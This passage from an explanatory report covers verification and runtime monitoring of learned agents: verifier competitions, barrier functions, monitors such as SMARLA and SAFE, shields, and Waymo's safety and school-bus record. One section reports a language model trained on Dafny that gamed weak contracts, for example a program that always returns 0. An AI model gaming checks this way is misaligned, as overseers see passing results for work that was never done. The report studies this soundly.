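| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the type of network and the size of the region, as well as the size of the network. For the transformers, each region contained the images whose pixels differed from a photograph by at most one brightness level out of 255. In a task based on indoor robot cameras, the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs about regions this small are useful against sensor noise, but they don't cover the much larger changes that a warehouse robot will meet in its first minute of work.

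These regions are also too small to rule out a coincidental cue. To prove that the robot's response to oil doesn't depend on the yellow sign, the company needs a region that contains oily aisles with and without the sign, and slight changes in brightness can't add or remove a sign. One option is to attach an image generator to the front of the policy. Ladner and colleagues describe such a network for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings in the generated picture. Nine verifiers settled all 60 checks on it. The resulting proofs cover a wide variety of pictures, but only those the generator can produce. If the generator never produces oil without a sign, the company still can't prove that the robot's response doesn't depend on the sign.

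### Mistakes by the verifier

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the competition's main track, which had 3,373 checks, the tool Agate gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, largely because of a late bug. The more established NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had the language model Claude write the code over two months.

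These figures count only the errors that the organisers could detect. If every tool wrongly reports a proof for the same check, there is no conflicting result to reveal the error. For example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks on the transformers. But the designers of this task had removed the cases where they could easily find counterexamples, so the task would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten faulty answers on other tasks. Another set of tests includes known counterexamples placed where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them, much as a company can plant faults in its robot to test a failure search. A stronger remedy is for verifiers to write out their proofs so that a simpler program can check each step. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal of the competition.

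### Whole trajectories

Proving that no sequence of decisions ends in a crash requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move. The verifier begins with a set of starting states, bounds the actions that the policy can take from them, and uses the model to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the process from that set. If none of these reachable sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory from the starting states can reach one within the time covered.

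Each step of the calculation adds some overestimate, and the next step builds on it. Suppose a robot is up to one metre from the centre of an aisle, so its position x lies between −1 and 1, and at each step its policy halves the distance by moving −0.5x. After one step, the robot is within half a metre of the centre. Simple interval arithmetic treats the position and the movement as unrelated, so it adds the range −1 to 1 to the range −0.5 to 0.5 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated range extends more than 57 metres each way, while the real robot is within a millimetre of the centre. Better methods keep track of how the movement depends on the position, which slows this growth but doesn't always stop it.

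A second annual competition tests verifiers on such problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that its controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, much smaller than the largest networks in the single-decision competition. One task involves an aircraft descending towards another that is about 130 feet below it. A system of nine small networks advises the pilot once per second, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. Because the pilot can follow the same advice more or less sharply, the verifiers assumed either a middling acceleration or the one that brought the aircraft closest together at each step. Two verifiers obtained these results:

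| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middling acceleration | Least favourable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

No policy could have passed in the last two rows, so those refutations don't show a fault in the networks. By the task's equations, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and descends at 25.5 feet per second will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot immediately climbs as hard as the model allows. At 22.5 feet per second a safe response exists, and whether the proof succeeds depends on which assumption about the pilot the verifier uses. The original requirement called for covering every sequence of accelerations a pilot might choose, and neither assumption does.

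In another task, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approaches another spacecraft. The controller appears safe in simulation, but nobody has proved that it is safe for the full set of starting states. With the verifier CORA, the reachable set "explodes over time". Another verifier produced a proof for half the range of starting speeds.

How a developer trains a policy can make it easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. One was trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and the other on whole sets of possible states. CORA needed 412 seconds to prove the property for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the other. A company that knows it will need a proof should plan for it before training begins.

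### Barrier functions

A barrier function makes it possible to prove that a policy is safe for an unlimited time without following trajectories. It assigns a number B to each state and must meet three conditions: B is zero or less in every starting state, B is positive in every unsafe state, and the policy never takes the agent from a state where B is zero or less to one where it is positive. The agent therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

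For a robot driving towards a rack at speed v from a distance d, with brakes that slow it by a metres per second every second, a natural choice is

B = v²/(2a) − d

The first term is the stopping distance, so B is zero or less as long as the robot can stop in time. If the robot has hit the rack, d is negative and B is positive. The verifier only has to check one step from each state, so errors don't accumulate. But it must check every state on the safe side of the barrier, a much larger region than the neighbourhood of one sensor reading.

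A suitable barrier function can be hard to find by hand, so researchers often train a second neural network to act as the barrier. The company then has to verify that network too. In the single-decision competition, 12 checks concerned trained certificates of this kind for systems with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all 12, and half of the certificates were false. The designers had deliberately included unfinished certificates, so this isn't a typical error rate, but it shows that a trained barrier isn't evidence of safety until somebody has checked it. Engineers can also use barrier functions to block unsafe actions during operation.

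### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample shows that a policy can fail but not how widely. Enumeration methods instead look for the whole set of inputs in X that lead to a forbidden output:

Γ = {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y}

A developer can use this map to collect more training data from the unsafe region or to see how much of the input space that region occupies. Computing the map exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is generally harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues report the following results for an aircraft collision-avoidance task.

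| Method | Unsafe region found (%) | Error (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 0 | 6,352 |
| PREMAP | 90.8 | 0 | 12.8 |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

ε-ProVe was nearly ten thousand times faster than the exact method, but its guarantee is only probabilistic, and it missed almost a tenth of the unsafe region. That matters little to a developer who wants to know where to collect data. It matters a great deal to one who plans to block the listed inputs and treat the rest as safe. For that purpose, a map that includes some safe inputs is better than one that leaves out unsafe ones, and some methods compute such outer bounds, although they don't scale well to large policies.

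The size of the unsafe region is not a failure probability, because it doesn't show how often the robot will encounter inputs in that region. The results of a failure search have the same limitation.

### Policies that are still out of reach

Most of these methods assume that the policy responds only to its current input. A robot with an internal memory may respond differently to the same aisle depending on what it saw a minute ago. Verifying such a policy requires knowing which memory states can occur, and there is no general way to determine this. If the verifier allows too many states, it will report failures that no real history could produce.

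Transformers, the networks behind language models, are difficult to prove things about because their attention mechanism isn't made of linear pieces and because they process histories of varying length. The small transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, so a proof about a whole language-model agent is still very far off.

The number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of robots. The company could check each robot separately, but two robots that each make a reasonable move may both enter the same gap. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when separate checks are enough to show that a team is safe.

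Proofs about trajectories and barriers also depend on a model of the system's dynamics, and real environments differ from that model. The verifier can allow for some disturbance, but the reachable sets then grow faster. In one driving task that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the allowed error in acceleration is only one ten-thousandth of a unit.

### A proof covers only the written property

The main difficulty is that somebody has to write down X and Y, and larger and faster verifiers would not remove it. If the company proves that its robot never drives forward into an obstacle, the robot may still reverse into a worker. If X contains only dry floors, the proof doesn't apply to oily ones.

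In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether each program meets a formal contract. The model earned most of its reward for programs that passed. Its average reward on new tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent of the maximum, which looked like rapid progress.

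Tan then read some of the programs. One task was about packing cowbells, but its contract required only that the result be zero or more. The model's program always returned 0. The verifier correctly found that this met the contract, but the program was useless. In another task, the contract contained a function that calculated the correct answer, and the program called it. That program would give correct results, so of the two, only the cowbell program shows how verified software can do the wrong thing.

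Tan examined only five tasks closely, so the share of the 58.1 per cent that came from such shortcuts is unknown. After Tan removed tasks with weak or revealing contracts, a new training run peaked at 24.7 per cent and ended at 9.7. Some of the drop from 58.1 per cent probably occurred because the filter also removed easy tasks.

The shortcuts appeared when the model was trained to pass the verifier. A company that trains its robot first and verifies it afterwards doesn't select for passing the verifier. But if it keeps retraining until the proof succeeds, it begins to select for policies that meet the written property, whether or not they do what the company intended.

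### Limits that cover situations nobody described

A defender of formal verification can reply that the property need not describe every situation. The barrier function for the rack contains only a speed, a distance and a braking rate, so it applies equally to a crate, a kneeling worker or an obstacle that nobody at the company has thought of. The company can also require the robot to reach its goal, as in the navigation task, so that it can't satisfy the limits just by standing still.

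This is a good reply, and the oil spill is a fair test of it. Suppose the company proved its barrier property with brakes that slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot stops in 0.56 metres. On oil, the brakes might slow it by only 0.5 metres per second every second, and it would need 2.25 metres to stop. The robot could then hit the rack without breaking the property as the company proved it, because the proof assumed the wrong value of a.

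The company can repair the proof by using the lower braking rate everywhere. The safe speed at distance d from an obstacle is √(2ad), where a is the braking rate, so at one metre the robot would have to slow to 1 metre per second instead of 2. It would drive at half the speed on every dry floor to be safe on the rare oily floor. The company might accept the lower speed near people, but it would still have to know how slippery a floor can get.

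The limit also concerns the distance the robot measures. If a worker is lying on the floor below the lidar beam, d is the distance to the rack behind the worker. The robot can satisfy the property and still run the worker over, so the proof needs separate evidence that the sensors detect people in any posture.

Broad limits therefore work best for harms that depend on a few quantities the agent can measure and control, within known physical ranges. Many harms that a software agent can cause are different. A developer could prove that a small program between the agent and a database never allows more than ten deletions an hour. But nobody can write "the old branch that the user meant" as a set of permitted outputs, so all ten deletions could be the wrong ones.

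## Monitoring an agent while it works

Developers run tests, searches and proofs before the warehouse robot starts its job, and these cover only the situations that somebody sampled, chose or wrote down. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, argues that no testing method can be sure of finding every unsafe behaviour, so developers also have to monitor the agent in use. A runtime monitor can respond to a spill that nobody anticipated if its measurements reveal the danger.

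### From observation to fallback

A typical monitor computes a risk score from observations such as camera images, wheel speed or numbers from inside the policy. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm that triggers a fallback. In *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025), the robot either abandons the task or hands control to a person.

Each step depends on the others. An accurate score doesn't help if the threshold is too high, or if the robot can't stop in time even after a prompt alarm. Most experiments test only the score, usually by reporting its AUROC, which here is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

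### Detectors of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector measures how far the current observation lies from those in training or in earlier successful runs. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how quantities vary together. Suppose the robot's wheel speed and motor effort normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If x and y are their distances from the average in standard deviations, the Mahalanobis distance D satisfies

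D² = (x² − 2 · 0.9 · xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²)

When wheel speed and motor effort are both two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1, which is not unusual. When wheel speed is two standard deviations above average and motor effort is two below, D is about 8.9. Neither reading is alarming by itself, but wheels that spin fast with little motor effort are probably slipping.

These detectors can raise false alarms in situations that are unfamiliar but safe, and they can miss familiar dangers. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested detectors on VAD, a system that plans a car's path from camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the path a human driver took, or if it introduced a collision. Unfamiliarity in VAD's internal image features predicted these failures no better than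 chance (AUROC 0.500), and unfamiliarity in its overhead view of the scene was only slightly better (0.526). Unfamiliarity was more useful for a network that draws lane maps, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

Gu and colleagues add that a general-purpose robot regularly receives new tasks, so a monitor that treated everything new as a failure would be much too strict.

### Measures of the policy's uncertainty

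Other monitors look for signs of uncertainty in the policy. They may draw several actions for the same observation and measure how much these differ. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so a monitor can check whether the new plan is consistent with the old one. A method called STAC makes this comparison using several samples of each plan.

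Sampling takes time. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that STAC took 224 milliseconds per check with a policy that takes 67 milliseconds to choose its actions. A monitor that relies on disagreement between a policy's plans will also tend to miss failures in which the plans agree. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports that the robot policy π₀ often fails this way, repeating the same unsuccessful grasp with successive plans that agree closely.

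### SMARLA: learning what comes before a violation

A monitor can also learn from past failures. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built *SMARLA*, which predicts safety violations by agents that use Q-learning. These agents estimate a Q-value for each available action, which is the total future reward they expect if they take that action. SMARLA needs the Q-values but not the network's weights or the agent's training data.

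There are far too many states to learn about individually, so SMARLA groups them. It divides each Q-value by a chosen width d and rounds up. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a

Suppose d is 5 and the Q-values of three actions are −42, −44 and −47. Dividing each by d and rounding up gives −8, −8 and −9. A state with Q-values of −41, −43 and −46 gives the same three numbers, so it joins the same group. In Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task that the same researchers used for STARLA, this grouping reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups.

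SMARLA represents an episode by a list of ones and zeros that shows which groups of states the agent has visited so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this list to estimate the probability of a violation. For Cart-Pole, the forest learned from 2,200 episodes, 215 of them unsafe. SMARLA updates the estimate after every step of a new episode.

The researchers also calculated a 95 per cent interval around this estimate,

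X̄ ± 1.96 · σ/√m

where X̄ is the average of the m trees' predictions and σ is their standard deviation. A cautious rule raises the alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50 per cent, and a stricter rule waits for the lower end. The interval reflects only disagreement among the trees. Adding trees would narrow it even if the whole forest were wrong, so it doesn't show that the prediction is 95 per cent reliable.

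Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes in each of three tasks. With the cautious rule, it caught all 99 violations in Cart-Pole, all 132 in Mountain Car and 40 of 59 in a highway task, where the agent has to avoid other cars. The table shows how many steps before the violation the alarm came.

| Task | End that must reach 50% | False alarms | Average warning (steps) | Shortest warning (steps) |
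|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Upper | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Mountain Car | Lower | 1 | 50.8 | 19 |
| Cart-Pole | Upper | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Cart-Pole | Lower | 0 | 83.4 | 8 |
| Highway | Upper | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Highway | Lower | 38 | 3.0 | 1 |

The highway results are much weaker. SMARLA missed about a third of the collisions, and its warnings came on average only three steps before the collision. The paper also reports this as 45 per cent of the episode remaining, but that share is large because episodes that end in a collision are short. Counting how often the agent visited each group, instead of only whether it did, added about one step of warning but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

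Every episode ran to its end, so the experiment doesn't show that acting on the alarms would have prevented the violations. The test episodes also came from the same simulator as the training episodes. When the agent entered a group of states missing from the training data, SMARLA ignored it. The researchers mention stopping the agent as an alternative, which seems the better default for a monitor meant to catch unforeseen problems.

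### Conformal thresholds

SMARLA's 50 per cent threshold is a convention. Conformal prediction instead chooses a threshold that limits false alarms. The company collects n successful episodes that it didn't use to train the monitor, and records the highest risk score in each. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the false-alarm rate it will accept. Now consider one more successful episode. If it is similar to the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands above the threshold, in one of the top n + 1 − k places. Therefore

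P(false alarm) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 19 episodes and α = 0.1, k is 18. Two of the twenty places lie above the threshold, so the probability of landing above it is 10 per cent.

If n is too small, k is larger than n and no recorded score has that rank. A 10 per cent limit requires at least 9 successful episodes and a 1 per cent limit at least 99. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, had only five calibration runs for each real robot task, too few for a 10 per cent limit, so they used 50 per cent.

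The limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. With 19 episodes, there is about an 8 per cent chance of collecting a set so uneventful that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20 per cent. The limit also guarantees nothing about missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

The derivation assumes that the calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. This holds if they all come independently from the same distribution. It fails if the new episode involves an oil spill and the others didn't, because an unusual score is then no longer equally likely in every episode. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold in novel situations, which are the main reason for having a monitor.

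Jadhav and colleagues measured false alarms in simulations with changes in lighting, objects and camera position. SAFE's fixed thresholds, set for a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, gave false alarms in 8.2 to 23.2 per cent of successful runs, depending on the set of tasks. A threshold adjusted after every successful run kept the overall rate below 9 per cent, but the rate still rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when lighting and objects changed together.

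The company can also include such changes in the calibration runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions. They reported F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were genuine. For π₀ on a real robot, the average F1 across thresholds rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But more than half of the runs failed, so an alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73. For a related policy, π₀-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for a constant alarm.

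### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the warehouse company's monitor catches 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of successful episodes. If the robot fails once in 1,000 episodes, the company can expect the following results from 100,000 episodes.

| Outcome | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 95 |
| Success | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 8.7 per cent, are genuine. For a failure probability p, Bayes' rule gives

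P(failure | alarm) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

If the robot fails once in 10,000 episodes, fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms are genuine. Half are genuine only if it fails in slightly more than 1 per cent of episodes. For half to be genuine with one failure in 1,000 episodes, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.095 per cent, and a conformal threshold can guarantee that rate only with at least 1,051 successful calibration episodes.

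SMARLA's results depend on the base rate in the same way. In Cart-Pole, 90 per cent of its alarms were genuine, but the agent broke the safety rule in about one test episode in ten. If violations occurred once in 10,000 episodes and the monitor worked equally well, it would raise about 122 false alarms for each genuine one.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the robot does when an alarm goes off. If it only pauses for five seconds, 999 unnecessary pauses in 100,000 episodes are a small drawback compared with preventing 95 accidents. But if each alarm calls a worker to the aisle, the worker will soon expect alarms to be false.

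A false-alarm rate per camera frame also means something very different from a rate per episode. *LSRE* (2025), a paper on driving monitors, reports a test on 30 minutes of normal simulated driving in which the classifier alone raised false alarms on 8.29 per cent of frames, or about two and a half minutes in total. Filtering the output over time cut this to 0.98 per cent, or about 18 seconds. Such filters can also delay genuine alarms, because a high score must persist before they raise one.

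### Results for robots and cars

SAFE monitors robot foundation models, which are large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements for many tasks. It uses a small network trained to predict failure from the model's internal activity. Gu and colleagues compared it with other monitors in simulation, on tasks from the monitors' training data and on new ones. The table gives the average AUROC over up to four combinations of model and simulator.

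| Signal | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's least likely output token | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar input (RND) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Distance from past successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 |

SAFE did best on new tasks, but its AUROC of 0.78 means a successful run gets a higher failure score than a failed one in more than a fifth of such pairs. This falls far short of the monitor in the warehouse example.

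These monitors mostly assess the current scene, which can look normal just before a bad movement. Liu and colleagues therefore predict how the scene will look to the monitor after the robot takes its proposed actions. Their monitor, ReAP, raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted scene looks risky. To check that the predictor used the actions, they replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm) fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

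On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates, with 40 test runs each. On simulated tasks that were not in its training, its balanced accuracy was only 0.68, even though the researchers had calibrated the thresholds on runs of those tasks. They also set a separate threshold for each half of the monitor, so the combined false-alarm rate can be up to twice the limit for each half.

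A monitor may also need replacing when the policy changes. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms. A fixed monitor's average AUROC was 0.62 on its original task and 0.54 after a switch to another task with its own fine-tuned policy. Updating the monitor's last layer after every run raised the AUROC on the new task to 0.66 but lowered it to 0.56 on the original task. The updates also require knowing how each run ended, and when an alarm stops the robot, it is impossible to observe whether the run would have failed.

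Advani and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the internal planning features of VAD, a driving model, predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.844. A classifier that used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path reached 0.900, and adding the internal features didn't improve it. Both classifiers were much worse at predicting plans that would pass within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, with AUROCs of about 0.70.

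Monitors can rely on coincidental cues too. When failure was defined as a planned heading more than ten degrees off, the best AUROC was 0.925, but the driving command alone gave 0.795. Headings mostly go wrong in turns, and on sharply curved paths every monitor was close to chance, so the monitors had largely learned to recognise turns. Elapsed time can be just as misleading. In one of Jadhav and colleagues' simulated task sets, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a timer could have caught all the failures with false alarms in about 10 per cent of successes. They avoided this by comparing scores only up to the length of the shortest run.

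### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that its rules forbid. To build one for a small task, engineers mark the unsafe states, then mark every state where all available actions could lead to a marked state. They repeat the second step until it adds no new states. The shield then permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a rack at three cells per step, with two free cells ahead, and can cut its speed by one each step. Even if it brakes immediately, it moves two cells in the next step and hits the rack in the step after. The state is therefore unsafe even though the robot hasn't hit anything yet, and the shield has to block any action that leads to it.

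According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small tasks with discrete states. A robot that sees through a camera has too many possible states to list. Engineers can instead use a barrier function, which needs only a few measured quantities, and block actions that would violate it. Either way, the shield relies on a model of the surroundings, and if that model omits wet floors, the shield has no basis for blocking the robot from driving onto one. Replacing actions can also put the policy in situations absent from its training, so the company should test the robot with the shield switched on.

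### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for conventional control software in the 1990s, keeps a simple controller ready to take over from a complex one. In the warehouse, the learned agent would drive most of the time, and a switch would transfer control while the simple controller could still bring the robot to safety. The switch and the simple controller would both be simple enough to verify, so the company could argue, without proving anything about the learned agent, that the robot avoids collisions. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems that contain complex functions, describes a similar arrangement called run-time assurance.

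The switch has to act early enough. Suppose it checks the robot every Δt seconds, and the simple controller brakes at a metres per second every second. For a robot moving at speed v, at distance d from an obstacle, it should hand over if

v · Δt + v²/(2a) ≥ d

At a speed of 1.5 metres per second, with a braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a check every 0.2 seconds, the switch hands over at 0.86 metres. This assumes that the agent can't speed up between checks. A switch based only on the braking distance of 0.56 metres could act 0.3 metres too late.

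The safety argument now depends on the sensors, the switch and the simple controller, which has to work in the conditions that trigger it. The rule needs no examples of failure and no learned risk score, which is a major advantage. But it still assumes a braking rate, and the same robot might need 2.25 metres to stop on oil.

An agent can also fail its task without colliding with anything. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the consequences of each high-level command and rejects commands that would make the car unsafe or its mission impossible. The paper reports that, in simulated highway driving with deliberately faulty commands, conventional safety checks missed the mission-level faults. The monitor improved mission success, but the improvement depended on both early detection and an effective fallback.

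### Confident mistakes, late alarms and missing fallbacks

The hardest failures to catch are those in which the agent mishandles a situation that looks familiar. A thin film of clear oil looks much like a clean floor. A robot that relies on yellow signs will compute its usual Q-values there, so SMARLA will have nothing to detect. A monitor is more likely to catch these failures if it uses information that the policy doesn't. For example, a wheel-slip sensor would detect the oil, but only once the robot was on it.

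Alarms can also come too late. Most monitors learn only from whether a run eventually failed, so they treat the normal start of a failed run as part of the failure. Ma and colleagues marked by hand when each run first went wrong and used some of these marks in training. For the policy π₀ on new tasks, this raised the AUROC for recognising failure at each moment from 0.77 for SAFE to 0.91, but it brought no improvement for another policy, OpenVLA. At the monitor's best threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure, though some alarms could still have been late.

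An alarm raised before a run ends may still come too late to prevent a failure. In a set of long simulated tasks, the updated monitor that Jadhav and colleagues tested flagged 48 per cent of failures in less time than the shortest successful run took, compared with 39 per cent for the fixed monitor. They point out that some of these failures may already have been unrecoverable when flagged. The warehouse robot needs 0.56 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor. A quarter of a second before a collision at that speed, it has less than 0.4 metres left, so an alarm then can only soften the impact.

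Some tasks have no safe fallback. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, a car that halts in a fast lane creates a new danger, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Designers can sometimes create a fallback in advance by making the agent save a copy of the database first, or by forbidding it to start a manoeuvre it couldn't abandon. Where they can't, nobody can respond usefully to an alarm, and the case for using the agent has to rest on evidence gathered before it started work.

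## What the record of driverless taxis shows

Driverless taxis regularly meet situations that nobody sampled, searched for or wrote down before the taxis entered service. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the best-documented record. It publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers, and US regulators publish documents about its failures. Its cars' automated driving system combines learned components with other software.

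### Crashes compared with human drivers

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 |
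| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95 |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires from operators of driverless cars. The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study that used the same approach, covered 56.7 million miles.

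The figure for serious crashes depends on very few events. The published rates imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If the human rate is exact, a 95 per cent Poisson interval for the reduction runs from 85 to 99 per cent. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but it could explain some of the results for single cities. Over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes, with about a 15 per cent chance of having none. Waymo also classes the severity of a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report. If two of these crashes proved serious, the overall reduction would fall from 95 to 91 per cent.

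The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated driverless cars would need to cover without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, but Waymo's main comparison doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. The human rates also exclude freeways and aren't adjusted for time of day. They average over all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo's cars would compare with a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo agrees that this comparison would be useful but says nobody has good figures for how far such people drive.

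The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, analysed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and keeping only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. For injury crashes the overall reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't a product of Waymo's method, although the IIHS had to judge which crashes a person would have reported.

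### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

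Waymo explained the fault that December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving system has features that keep it from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had been present for some time without causing this problem, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

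Both requirements make sense, and the trouble came from how the system resolved a conflict between them. The update changed a different function, so a test that measured only the accuracy of the new predictions could have missed the problem.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents that month, after Waymo had announced software updates. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka wrote to Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) about a letter in which the district listed 19 incidents and asked the company to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school.

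A later incident had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The system then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The software had stopped and asked for help, as a cautious agent should, but the fallback failed because the assistant gave the wrong answer. In a count of violations, this incident would look the same as those in September.

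On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which is based on the regulator's filing, notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

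Incidents continued after the fix, so it did not end the behaviour, but it may have made them less frequent. Waymo finished installing the fix eight weeks after the first known event, which it dates to 22 September 2025, and the query opened about 51 weeks later. If, for example, 40 incidents happened before the fix was finished and 60 after, the average would have fallen from 5 a week to about 1.2. School holidays and changes in fleet size would further complicate the comparison.

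### Closed freeway lanes

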